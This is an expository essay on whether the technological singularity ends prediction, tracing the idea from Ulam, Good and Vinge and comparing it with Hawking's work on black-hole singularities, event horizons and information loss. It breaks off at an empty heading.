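# The singularity as a prediction, and what forecasts mean beyond a transition point

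## What does it mean to say that prediction ends at the singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed future transition, usually the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which present models of the world no longer apply. Most writers expect this intelligence to be a machine, though some allow for enhanced human brains or networks of people and computers. Many also say that nobody living before the transition can foresee what comes after it.

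The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is not well-behaved, such as x = 0 for 1/x. Physicists use it in the theory of black holes, and Stephen Hawking wrote of a singularity at which the power to predict the future would break down. The writer Stewart Brand quotes that line in *The Singularity* (1999). He thought the borrowed idea was already leading people to treat events some decades away as unknowable, where earlier generations would have called them unknown, and to start seeing haste as a virtue.

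### How the claim about prediction got in

In his memoir *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs "as we know them" would have to end. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves especially erratically. The function e^(1/z), for complex numbers z, has one at zero. In any neighbourhood of zero, it takes every value except zero infinitely often, so its values don't settle towards anything as z approaches zero. Ulam does not say whether either man had this technical sense in mind. He also does not mention prediction in the sentence, and a person might foresee the end of human affairs in their familiar form in some detail or not at all.

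The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument, too, contains nothing about a limit to foresight, and his claim about the last invention is itself a prediction about what follows the threshold.

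Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, brought the two ideas together and added the limit on prediction. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry comes from his piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. As evidence, he said that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that they needed a nuclear war in any story set more than a century ahead, to hold progress back enough to keep the world intelligible.

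In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, Vinge said that he had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His reasoning was that the creative impetus would no longer come from humans, and so the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable". He distinguished this from von Neumann's idea, in which, as he read it, technology advances until the situation becomes unknowable. For Vinge the cause had to be the creation of something smarter than a human. (The unknowability is Vinge's reading; Ulam's sentence does not contain it.)

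*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay prepared for a NASA-sponsored symposium, gives the fullest statement of the claim. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and called its arrival a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His argument is about speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would bring a future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. This is an argument for enormous and perhaps very quick change. When Vinge discusses what people can foresee, he returns to the science-fiction writers, who "felt an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable.

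Vinge says that all models fail, but later in the same essay he offers a tentative one. He expects the new minds to communicate at variable and sometimes very high bandwidths, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. He suggests that the best guesses about their world will come from thinking about minds that surpass ours in more than speed.

### Several claims under one word

By 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had found at least three distinct ideas in use under the name "singularity": verticality (change so fast that a graph of it looks like a wall), superintelligence, and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear which were part of the definition. If very fast change and superintelligence both arrived, but people had foreseen the results quite well, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong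 about its nature. Bostrom thought the choice was purely verbal but still worth settling, because people who choose differently misunderstand one another.

The three need not occur together. A superintelligence might change the world slowly if it had to wait for factories and experiments. Growth could be very fast but still quite regular. And many things, such as next month's weather, are hard to predict even without any new intelligence.

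In the late 1990s Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished three meanings of the singularity: a "transcension", in which people turn into something wholly different; an inflexion point, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow; and a prediction horizon, the date past which nobody can work out what is going on. (Forecasters use "prediction horizon" more precisely, for the time after which a forecast does no better than a simple baseline such as the long-run average.) Sandberg later collected nine meanings from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and found that Vinge's essay alone used several.

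The inflexion point shows how far some of these meanings are from any failure of foresight. Sandberg models it with logistic growth, the S-shaped curve that appears when growth runs into a ceiling. If X is the amount of knowledge, K the most that anyone can know and r a growth rate, then

X′(t) = r (K − X(t)) X(t).

Growth is nearly exponential at first, is fastest when X reaches K/2, and then slows towards zero. The curve is symmetrical about that midpoint, so the gap below the ceiling ten years after the midpoint equals the level ten years before it. Anyone who knew that knowledge followed this equation, and knew the two constants, could forecast the second half of the curve from the first. A singularity in this sense would not prevent prediction, although it might well be hard to estimate K, the ceiling, from real data in advance.

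Yudkowsky (2007) sorted advocates of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. The second school, Event Horizon, is named after the boundary of a black hole, because no signal from inside that boundary can reach a distant observer.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. |
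| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits. |

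The core claims support one another, but the strong claims are mostly incompatible. Yudkowsky gives the example of extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict something about 2099. This is the strong form of accelerating change. It contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which holds that a world shaped by such minds can't be predicted, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, which implies that progress would by then be much faster than the old curve. A writer who cites Moore's law to show that the singularity is near, and then says that nothing beyond it can be known, may be consistent if the curve is supposed to hold only up to the singularity, but Moore's law doesn't support the second claim.

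Some definitions of the singularity don't include any limit on what people can predict. *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a formulation from Eden and colleagues (2012) with three components: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Recent popular usage is looser still. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity and described it as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Someone could accept that description and still make forecasts for the following year.

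### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that prediction ends at the singularity can be strong or weak. The strong unpredictability claim is that nothing about the world after the threshold can be known beforehand. The weak unpredictability claim is that that world is harder to foresee than the results of earlier changes were.

The strong and weak claims take very different evidence to refute. The strong claim is that nothing about the later world can be known in advance, so a single piece of genuine advance knowledge refutes it, even if it is trivial. The weak claim is that the later world is harder to foresee than the results of earlier changes, and one good prediction doesn't refute that. A critic would need to show that people can foresee the later world about as well as, say, someone in 1750 could have foreseen the consequences of steam power.

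Writers shift between the weak and strong versions of the claim. The LessWrong entry on the event horizon thesis begins with the weak version, in which the results of superintelligence are unpredictable in a way "qualitatively different" from those of other technological advances. Its next sentence gives the strong version, comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, beyond which we cannot see. Vinge moved from the strong version to the weak one over the years. In a 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, he wrote that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked to speculate about the world afterwards and regarded some scenarios as more likely than others, which is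 incompatible with the strong version.

Vinge still defended the word "singularity". On the same Extropians email list, he explained that "horizon" sounded too much like the technological horizons of the past, which the flexible human mind had adapted to. He expected this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. The economist Robin Hanson had organised the debate around Vinge's version of the idea, hoping to find something definite enough to analyse. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans.

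### What a prediction has to contain

Hanson's complaint raises the question of what makes a prediction "definite enough". It needs an observable outcome, so that people who disagree beforehand can agree afterwards about what happened. It needs a time, because without one any failure can be explained as a delay. It needs a probability, since "could" and "may" are compatible with any outcome. It also needs some possible result that would count against it.

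Ulam's memoir contains both a vague forecast and one specific enough to check. The remark about an essential singularity has no date or probability, and the phrase "as we know them" makes it compatible with almost any future. But Ulam also records that after the Second World War von Neumann thought an almost immediate new calamity extremely likely. That forecast was definite enough for Ulam to report, with relief, that it had proved wrong. Good's paper also makes a forecast specific enough to check. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The forecast has a fairly clear outcome, an exact deadline and a probability above one half, and no one had built such a machine when the century ended.

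One miss does not refute a probability, however. Someone who says 60 per cent expects to be wrong four times in ten. What forecasters need is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened, and the most common one is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Read Good's phrase as 60 per cent, and his score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A sceptic in 1965 who had said 10 per cent would have scored 0.01, and someone who shrugged and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Had the machine appeared in 1999, Good would have scored 0.16 and the sceptic 0.81. A single question proves little about anybody's judgement, so forecasters average the score over many.

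Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but announces p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster is honest, and it is largest, at 0.25, when q is one half.

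Under such a scoring rule, the two unpredictability claims seem to be about scores. The weak claim is, roughly, that forecasts reaching past the threshold will score worse than comparable forecasts made before earlier upheavals. The strong claim implies that they will score no better than a forecast that reflects complete ignorance.

The claim that no forecast works beyond the singularity is an odd sort of prediction because it is about forecasts, including those that nobody has made yet. A forecast that the singularity will happen is about the world, and if it has a date and a probability, anyone can grade it once the date has passed. The singularity's arrival would not settle whether forecasts about what follows it fail. To check that, someone would have to collect forecasts made before the singularity about the world after it and score them against what happened, but people who believe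 the claim see no point in making such forecasts.

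## What did Hawking mean by a breakdown of predictability?

Hawking made two claims about the failure of prediction. The first was that the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, cannot be used to predict what happens at a singularity. In 1976 he added that black holes destroy information when they evaporate, so even a physicist who knew all the laws of nature could not work out exactly what they leave behind. He withdrew the second claim in 2004. The first still stands, although physicists disagree about what follows from it.

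### How general relativity makes predictions

A prediction in Newton's physics starts from the state of the world at one moment. Observers in general relativity don't share a single moment, so physicists instead start from a slice, a three-dimensional surface that cuts across four-dimensional spacetime. A slice is a Cauchy surface if every possible path of a particle or light ray, followed as far as it goes in both directions, crosses it exactly once. The geometry and matter on such a surface fix everything before and after it. *A critical appraisal of the singularity theorems* (2021) includes this in the definition, where the initial data "determine the full spacetime completely".

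This works because no influence travels faster than light. Anything that affects a later event must reach it along some path, and if all such paths cross the slice, the data there already include the influence. If a path misses the slice, an unrecorded influence could arrive along it. The events with no such path in their past make up the slice's Cauchy development. *The Nature of Space and Time*, Hawking and Penrose's joint lectures from 1994, describes it as the region one can predict from data on the slice.

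Some solutions of Einstein's equations have no Cauchy surface. In the rotating universe that Kurt Gödel found in 1949, a traveller can start from any event and loop back into its past, so no slice meets every path exactly once. This universe contains no singularity, as Senovilla and Garfinkle point out in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (2014). Prediction from a slice can therefore fail even without a singularity.

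### What a singularity is

Calling a singularity a point of infinite density is loose, though popular accounts usually do it, and Hawking did too in *Roger Penrose Public Lecture*, a talk at Oxford late in his life. A point of spacetime needs a well-behaved geometry around it, and a singularity has none, so it has no position or date. The Schwarzschild solution, which describes the simplest black hole, one that does not rotate, contains no matter, so its density is zero everywhere. Its curvature grows without limit towards the centre, in proportion to M/r³ for a hole of mass M at radius r.

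Infinite curvature would also be an unreliable way to define a singularity. As Hawking noted in his 1994 lectures, someone could cut the region of extreme curvature out of the model and call the rest the whole of spacetime. In some singular spacetimes, all the standard measures of curvature are zero. Similarly, a paper cone is flat everywhere around its tip, but the tip itself is still singular.

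Cutting out a region of spacetime leaves a trace, because paths that would have entered the region stop short. Penrose used this trace in 1965, and it became the standard test for a singularity. In Hawking's version, a spacetime is singular if the path of some freely falling particle or light ray begins or ends after a finite time, and no larger spacetime exists in which the path could continue. (No time passes along a light ray, so a quantity called the affine parameter is used instead.) The second condition excludes artificial cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* gives the example of a flat sheet with the outline of Ingrid Bergman cut out of it. Paths stop at the edge of the hole, but they can all continue if the piece is put back.

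Even this test misses some cases. The physicist Robert Geroch constructed a spacetime in which every freely falling path continues forever, but an astronaut in a rocket with a finite amount of fuel can still follow a path that ends. There is no fully satisfactory definition of a singularity yet. The singularity theorems don't need one, because they prove only that some path ends, and nearly everyone accepts that as sufficient for a singularity.

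### The singularity theorems

In 1939 Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated that a perfectly spherical star made of dust collapses to a singularity. Penrose proved in 1965 that a singularity still forms when the star is lumpy and churning, as real stars are, even though its infalling parts might miss one another.

He made three assumptions. The first is that gravity focuses light and never spreads it, which holds if energy is nowhere negative. The second is that there is an infinite Cauchy surface. The third is that gravity has become strong enough somewhere to create a closed trapped surface. When a sphere in ordinary space emits a flash of light, one shell of light moves inwards and shrinks while another moves outwards and grows. If the surface is trapped, both shells shrink. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, sets out the proof, which runs roughly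 as follows.

1. Let θ be the rate at which the cross-section of a thin bundle of light rays grows as the rays leave the trapped surface. Both families of rays are converging, so θ starts at some negative value θ₀.
2. The assumption about energy gives dθ/dλ ≤ −θ²/2, where λ is the affine parameter. It follows that 1/θ rises at a rate of at least 1/2. It starts at −1/|θ₀|, so it reaches zero by λ = 2/|θ₀| at the latest. There θ is minus infinity and neighbouring rays cross.
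3. Crossing rays are no disaster in themselves, since any lens produces them. But once a ray has crossed its neighbours, it no longer lies on the boundary of the region that the trapped surface can influence. If every ray continued as far as its crossing point, that boundary would consist of finite pieces of light rays. It would be a closed surface of finite size, with no edge.
4. Each event on the boundary can slide back along a particle path to the Cauchy surface, and no two events land in the same place. The whole closed boundary would then fit, without folds or tears, into an infinite space of the same dimension. This is impossible, for the same reason that nobody can flatten an entire sphere onto a plane without folding or cutting it.
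5. At least one light ray must therefore stop before it gets that far.

Penrose's conclusion doesn't specify where or why the ray stops, or whether the curvature becomes infinite there. According to *Light Rays, Singularities, and All That* (2019), physicists speak of a "singularity theorem" because they presume that the ray ends for the same reason as in the Schwarzschild solution.

The theorem also leaves prediction from a slice intact. Penrose assumed a Cauchy surface, which is a slice whose data fix every event in the spacetime. At least one light ray in that spacetime comes to an end, but as Romero points out, the theorem doesn't imply that causes stop having definite effects.

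Hawking's first theorems, which applied the method to the early universe, assumed a Cauchy surface as well. This bothered him because he might have proved only that the universe lacks such a surface, which he thought much less interesting than a beginning of time. In 1970 he and Penrose published a theorem without that assumption. They assumed instead that there are no loops in time, that gravity attracts, and that every path meets some curvature that focuses neighbouring paths. They also needed strong gravity somewhere, in the form of a trapped surface, a universe whose space closes on itself, or a point whose light rays begin to reconverge.

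Their proof depends on the fact that a free-fall path between two events takes the longest of all paths by the traveller's own clock, but only if neighbouring free-fall paths have not refocused on the way. Under the theorem's conditions, this refocusing happens along every free-fall path that goes on long enough.

Hawking sketches the case of a closed universe with a slice S through it. He first supposes that the region predictable from S has finite extent. Light rays then form its outer boundary, and some ray winds round within that boundary forever unless it ends. If the ray never ended, refocusing would let a slower-than-light particle travel between two events on the ray. No such particle can travel between two events on the boundary, so the ray must end.

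If the predictable region is instead not finite, some particle path stays inside it arbitrarily far into the past and the future. For pairs of events further and further apart on this path, the longest-lasting routes between them approach a limiting path. If the limiting path never ended, it and the routes close to it would contain refocusing, so those routes could not be the longest. The limiting path must therefore end too.

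### The event horizon

The event horizon of a non-rotating black hole, which no signal can cross outwards, lies at the radius r = 2GM/c², where G is Newton's constant, M is the hole's mass and c is the speed of light. Physicists once called this surface the "Schwarzschild singularity" because the usual formula for the geometry divides by zero there. In the early 1930s Georges Lemaître showed that a change of coordinates removes the division by zero. Longitude is similarly undefined at the North Pole, although the Earth's surface is normal there.

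A traveller could not detect the horizon by any local measurement. Its position depends on the future, because matter that falls in later can trap light that would otherwise have escaped. The horizon limits who can receive a signal, and Einstein's equations hold on both sides of it.

The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has a mass of about 4.3 million Suns. If it did not rotate, its horizon would have a radius of nearly 13 million kilometres. The difference in gravity between a traveller's head and feet at the horizon would be about a ten-thousandth of the gravity on Earth's surface. Hawking told his Oxford audience that someone falling into such a large hole would notice nothing in particular at the horizon.

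Inside, the radius r behaves like a time. It has to decrease, just as a person has to age, so the singularity is a moment in the traveller's future and no steering can avoid it. Sideways motion only shortens the fall. The longest possible time from the horizon to the end, by the traveller's own watch, is

τ = (1/c) ∫₀ᴿ dr / √(R/r − 1) = πR/2c = πGM/c³,

where R = 2GM/c². For one solar mass, GM/c³ is 4.93 microseconds. For the Milky Way's hole the limit comes to about 67 seconds. A traveller who falls freely from far away gets about 28.

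Known physics covers almost all of this. When a time τ remains before the singularity, the difference in acceleration across a body of length L is about 4L/9τ². For a person two metres tall, this difference exceeds ten times Earth's gravity only in the last tenth of a second. General relativity should hold until roughly 10⁻⁴³ seconds before the singularity, when the curvature becomes so extreme that quantum effects on gravity are as large as gravity itself. A physicist who stayed outside could calculate what the traveller's watch and instruments would read up to then. The traveller could check the calculation but could not send back the result.

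The real hole rotates, and the exact solution for a rotating hole has a second, inner horizon. Data from outside the hole do not determine what happens beyond that inner horizon. Most physicists expect that in a real hole, infalling matter and radiation would destroy the smooth region there.

### Cosmic censorship

A singularity that lies in the future of everyone who can meet it does not undermine predictions made elsewhere. A naked singularity, one that distant observers could see, would undermine their predictions. Paths would start at it and reach those observers without crossing any earlier slice, so no earlier data could determine what arrived along them. Hawking's 1976 complaint, quoted by Romero, concerns this situation: "One does not know what will come out of a singularity." The Big Bang has the same structure, since everything in the universe lies in its future.

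Romero thinks such language is misleading because it treats a singularity as an object that emits things, when it is only a sign that the model is incomplete. He is right that general relativity contains no such object. But a model with a naked singularity would have the same gap in its predictions however we described the singularity.

Penrose conjectured that such cases don't occur in nature, an idea called cosmic censorship. The weak form says that event horizons hide every singularity formed by collapse, so distant observers can go on predicting what they will see. The strong form says that all of spacetime has a Cauchy surface, which would make prediction possible inside the hole too. Hawking called the weak form almost certainly true because several attempts to disprove it had failed. Those failures support the conjecture but don't prove it, and Durham University's *Naked singularities*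 (2024) still lists it among the most important open problems in mathematical physics. Physicists state the conjecture for generic starting conditions because very finely tuned ones can produce a naked singularity.

Recent work has looked for versions of the cosmic censorship conjecture that survive quantum effects. The essay *Quantum censors* (2025) uses exact solutions that include the effect of quantum matter on spacetime, and finds that this effect creates horizons around singularities that would otherwise be naked. In *Cryptographic Censorship*, Engelhardt, Folkestad and colleagues (2025) prove that a horizon must exist when the equivalent quantum system scrambles its state almost randomly. In *A Quantum Weak Cosmic Censorship and Its Proof*, Kumar (2026) derives a quantum form of the conjecture from entropy. All three results depend on assumptions about how quantum matter and gravity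 combine, and the original conjecture remains unproved.

### The 1976 argument

If cosmic censorship holds, the breakdown of predictability at the singularity stays inside the black hole, at least in classical physics. Hawking came to think that in quantum theory it also affects the world outside. He submitted his paper in August 1975 as "The Breakdown of Physics in Gravitational Collapse", and changed "Physics" to "Predictability" to satisfy a referee. Belot, Earman and Ruetsche (1999) tell this story in *The Hawking Information Loss Paradox* and examine each step of his argument.

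The argument depends on the difference between two kinds of quantum state. A pure state is the fullest description of a system that quantum theory allows. Most measurements on a system in a pure state have uncertain results, but at least one exact and complete measurement has a certain result. A mixed state is a set of pure states with a probability for each, and no exact and complete measurement on it has a certain result. The standard equations always turn a pure state into a pure state, and they can be run backwards, so the final state determines the initial one. Physicists call this property unitarity, and it is what they mean by saying that information survives.

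Hawking began with his own discovery that a black hole gives off radiation like a hot body, at a temperature inversely proportional to its mass. The radiation carries energy away, so the hole shrinks. In the usual picture, the radiation comes from pairs of correlated particles, one of which escapes while the other falls in. While the hole exists, the radiation outside is in a mixed state, which is normal for one part of a larger system that may still be pure. If the hole evaporates completely, only the radiation is left, and it is still mixed. A pure state has then turned into a mixed one, which the standard equations forbid.

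Some steps in this argument are more secure than others. Belot and colleagues regard the existence of the radiation as well established. The shrinking is less certain because, when they wrote, nobody had fully calculated how the radiation acts back on the hole. The last two steps, that the hole disappears entirely and that it leaves a mixed state, are the most controversial.

The loss would affect knowledge of the past as well as the future. A black hole formed from matter and one formed from antimatter, with the same mass, charge and rotation, would emit the same radiation. A physicist who collected all of it could not tell whether matter or antimatter had collapsed.

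In the paper's abstract, Hawking (1976) writes that the breakdown "is not merely a result of our ignorance of the correct theory". He calls it a fundamental limit on prediction, in addition to the limit set by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Normally a physicist has data on an initial surface and makes measurements on a final one. A black hole adds a "hidden surface", about which an outside observer can know only a few quantities, such as mass, charge and rotation. On this view, better instruments or equations would not help, because the missing information is no longer anywhere in the observer's universe.

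The 1976 claim still left much predictable. Hawking proposed a "principle of ignorance", by which the hidden surface is equally likely to emit any configuration of particles compatible with what the observer knows. He also introduced an operator that turns the probabilities describing the initial situation into those describing the final one. In his Oxford lecture he said that a black hole could emit a working television set or the complete works of Shakespeare, but that the chance is very low and heat radiation is far more likely. A forecaster could use his rule to state a probability for any measurement on the radiation, and the forecast could be graded with a scoring rule. But the forecaster could not, even in principle, calculate an exact final quantum state from the initial one.

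### From lost information to bad weather

Many particle physicists rejected the argument because it violated unitarity. In his 1992 review *Do Black Holes Destroy Information?*, the Caltech physicist John Preskill admits that he was at first inclined to dismiss it as "an unwarranted extrapolation from an untrustworthy approximation", but found on closer study that the paradox was serious. In 1997 he bet Hawking and Kip Thorne that information escapes from black holes, with the loser to provide an encyclopedia.

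In July 2004 Hawking announced that he had changed his mind. "So we can be sure of the past and predict the future," he told the BBC, the Sun Journal reported. He gave Preskill an encyclopedia of baseball.

Hawking published the argument a year later in *Information Loss in Black Holes*. In quantum theory, physicists calculate the probability of a result by adding up contributions from all the histories that could lead to it. Hawking considered an observer who sends particles in from very far away and measures what returns. This observer can never be sure that a black hole formed, so the sum must include histories with a hole and histories without one. In the histories with a permanent hole, the traces of what fell in fade to nothing at late times, so only the histories without a hole still contribute, and these preserve information. Hawking compared the outcome to burning an encyclopedia.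 Somebody who kept all the smoke and ashes would still have the information, but it would be very hard to read.

The argument did not settle the matter. In 2005, *Matters of Gravity*, the newsletter of the APS Topical Group in Gravitation, described it as schematic, with more detailed calculations expected to follow. AdS/CFT, a conjecture from string theory, gave many physicists a different reason to believe that information survives. Under this conjecture, gravity in a certain kind of curved space is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. The boundary theory is unitary, so it preserves information. *What the information paradox is not* (2011) objects that this equivalence does not identify the mistake in Hawking's reasoning. Anyone who assumes an ordinary black hole in such a space can repeat the 1976 argument, and must then either accept that information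 is lost or doubt the equivalence.

Hawking changed the picture once more in a short paper without equations. Hawking (2014), in *Information Preservation and Weather Forecasting for Black Holes*, proposes that collapse never produces a true event horizon. It produces only an apparent horizon, which holds light back for a time and later releases it. The matter inside moves chaotically, so tiny differences in its state grow quickly. The collapsed object then radiates "deterministically but chaotically", and information is lost only in the sense in which it is lost to weather forecasters, who can't see more than a few days ahead. (Later he worked with Malcolm Perry and Andrew Strominger on the idea that the horizon itself stores the information.)

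The limit Hawking described in 2014 is much weaker than the one he announced in 1976. In 1976 he argued that even complete knowledge of the initial state would not be enough to calculate the final one. By 2014 he thought it would be enough, but that nobody could have such knowledge or do the calculation.

### Where physics stands in 2026

The evidence increasingly supports Hawking's reversal on information. Don Page pointed out in 1993 that if information survives, the entropy of the radiation, which measures how mixed its state is, must first rise and then fall back to zero as the hole disappears. Hawking's original calculation gives only the rise. Since 2019 several groups have also derived the fall by applying a new formula for entropy to a theory with quantum matter and classical spacetime. Bousso (2025) reports in *Robust Singularity Theorem* that this result has been proved in one special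 setting. These calculations give the radiation's entropy but not its detailed state, so physicists still disagree about how the information gets out.

Whether there is a singularity inside the black hole matters little for this puzzle. Engelhardt and Nagar (2026), in *A Quantum Singularity Theorem for the Evaporating Black Hole*, call the singularity's presence or absence "inessential" because the discrepancy with Hawking's calculation appears while curvature is still low.

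The singularities themselves have proved hard to remove. Penrose assumed that energy is never negative, and quantum fields violate this, most relevantly in the process that makes black holes evaporate. Many physicists hoped that the violation would save spacetime from ending. In *The Generalized Second Law implies a Quantum Singularity Theorem* (2010), Aron Wall replaced the assumption with a law of entropy. He used the generalized entropy,

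S = A/4Għ + S_out,

where A is the area of a horizon, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and S_out is the entropy of the matter outside. (The units make c and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1.) The generalized second law is the conjecture that S never decreases. Wall's proof, however, held only in the limit where quantum effects on spacetime are vanishingly small.

Bousso extended the theorem to cases where quantum corrections are not small, including black holes that shrink as they radiate. He assumes for contradiction that no light ray ends. One of the rays leaving a trapped region then travels for ever, and the boundary of its past is a horizon. By the second law, generalized entropy cannot decrease along that horizon. But Bousso defines "trapped" so that the entropy must decrease somewhere along it. This contradiction means that some ray must end. As long as spacetime keeps a definite geometry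 and quantum corrections remain under control throughout, the theorem rules out any "bounce", in which collapsing matter turns round and expands again.

Two extensions followed in 2026. Engelhardt and Nagar dropped the assumption of a Cauchy surface, which the standard models of a completely evaporating black hole lack, and proved that these models are singular too. *Entropy Obstruction to Closed Semiclassical Bounces* (2026) covers spatially finite universes, which Bousso's theorem did not cover.

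Quanta Magazine's *Singularities in Space-Time Prove Hard to Kill* (2025) reports several doubts about Bousso's result. Edgar Shaghoulian objects that the theorem assumes an unlimited variety of particles, when only about 17 are known. Surjeet Rajendran, who works on bouncing universes, is willing to give up the generalized second law, which has much evidence but no general proof. The theorem also does not cover a full quantum theory of gravity, in which the area of a surface may have no definite meaning. Hong Liu expects singularities to vanish in such a theory, while Engelhardt is sure that black holes contain "some notion of singularity" even there.

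Work on regular black holes, which have a horizon but no singularity, approaches the problem by changing Einstein's equations. Bueno (2024), in *Regular Black Holes From Pure Gravity*, adds terms with increasingly high powers of the curvature, which matter only where gravity is extreme. Any finite number of these terms weakens the singularity, and an infinite series removes it if the coefficients meet some mild conditions. The construction needed at least five spacetime dimensions. *Regular black holes from Oppenheimer-Snyder collapse* (2025) repeats the 1939 calculation for a dust star under such equations and finds no singularity at any stage. Borissova and Carballo-Rubio extended the approach to the real world's four dimensions in *Regular black holes from pure gravity in four dimensions* (2026).

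These models do not contradict Bousso's theorem, because they change the laws of gravity where curvature is high. They show that equations without singularities are possible, but nobody has derived the required infinite series from an established quantum theory of gravity. Removing the singularity would not automatically restore prediction either. In the usual static models, an inner horizon surrounds the smooth core, and data on a slice outside the hole do not determine everything a traveller could meet beyond that horizon.

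## Does the comparison with black holes hold?

In 1983, Vinge compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes his sentence, which calls the transition "impenetrable". That word mixes the idea of the event horizon, which stops an outsider from seeing in, with that of the centre, where general relativity can no longer predict what happens.

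### How the event horizon got in

Vinge's 1993 essay doesn't mention black holes or event horizons, though it is often credited with the comparison. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* attributes to it a comparison to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", which also gets the physics wrong. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) credits the essay with an "unknowable prediction horizon", but the passage it quotes is about science-fiction writers.

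The essay does use one image from physics, when Vinge writes that the singularity moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed, "like the shock in a compressible flow". When a blunt-nosed aircraft passes the speed of sound, a shock forms well ahead of it and moves closer as the aircraft speeds up. Pressure and density jump across the shock, and the equations for smooth flow fail there. Engineers can still calculate the conditions behind the shock from those in front, because mass, momentum and energy are conserved. At twice the speed of sound, air that passes straight through a shock comes out at 4.5 times the pressure and about 2.7 times the density. Vinge was probably thinking only of the approach to the singularity, but in his image the conditions beyond the transition can be predicted.

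In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained the name by two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing has to become infinite. The function |x|, for example, is finite near zero, but its slope jumps there from −1 to 1. In physics, according to the slides, a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is the weak unpredictability claim. Vinge had earlier given the writer Kevin Kelly a stronger reason for the name, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" (reproduced by Elon University).

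The inventor Ray Kurzweil moved the comparison from the centre of the black hole to its edge. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) denied that computation or intelligence would become infinite, and said that the region of interest was really the event horizon. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote more explicitly that the metaphor had never referred to a point of infinity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, uses both parts of the black hole. He compares the centre, where quantities such as density become meaningless, to a level of intelligence that IQ tests can no longer measure. He compares the horizon to the limit of our foresight, since we can't "peek into" a black hole before crossing its horizon.

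### Two readings

On the singularity reading, prediction fails because our theory stops giving answers, so moving closer doesn't help and only a better theory will. On the horizon reading, we can't see inside from where we are. We may already have a good theory and lack only observations, which an observer could make by falling in.

The horizon reading doesn't show that the future is unpredictable. A horizon stops signals from getting out, but no signals reach us from any part of the future, with or without superhuman machines, and people still predict it by working forwards from what they know now. A horizon doesn't prevent that. Matter and light fall freely into a black hole, so a physicist can use data from outside to calculate much of what happens inside. For example, anyone who knows the mass of a non-rotating black hole can calculate the longest time that an object has left after crossing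 the horizon. Kelly overlooks this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, when he writes that nothing whatever can be known about the future of an object that has passed the point of no return.

So the horizon reading needs a further reason why working forwards would fail at this particular transition. The obvious candidate is that our models stop applying there, which is the singularity reading.

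In general relativity, a path that reaches a singularity ends, and the theory contains no later region to predict. Most writers on the technological singularity expect history to continue, so the comparison with a black hole's singularity fits poorly. The inner horizon of a rotating black hole is a better match, because the exact solution continues past it and only the ability to predict from outside data is lost.

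### A theorem and a conjecture

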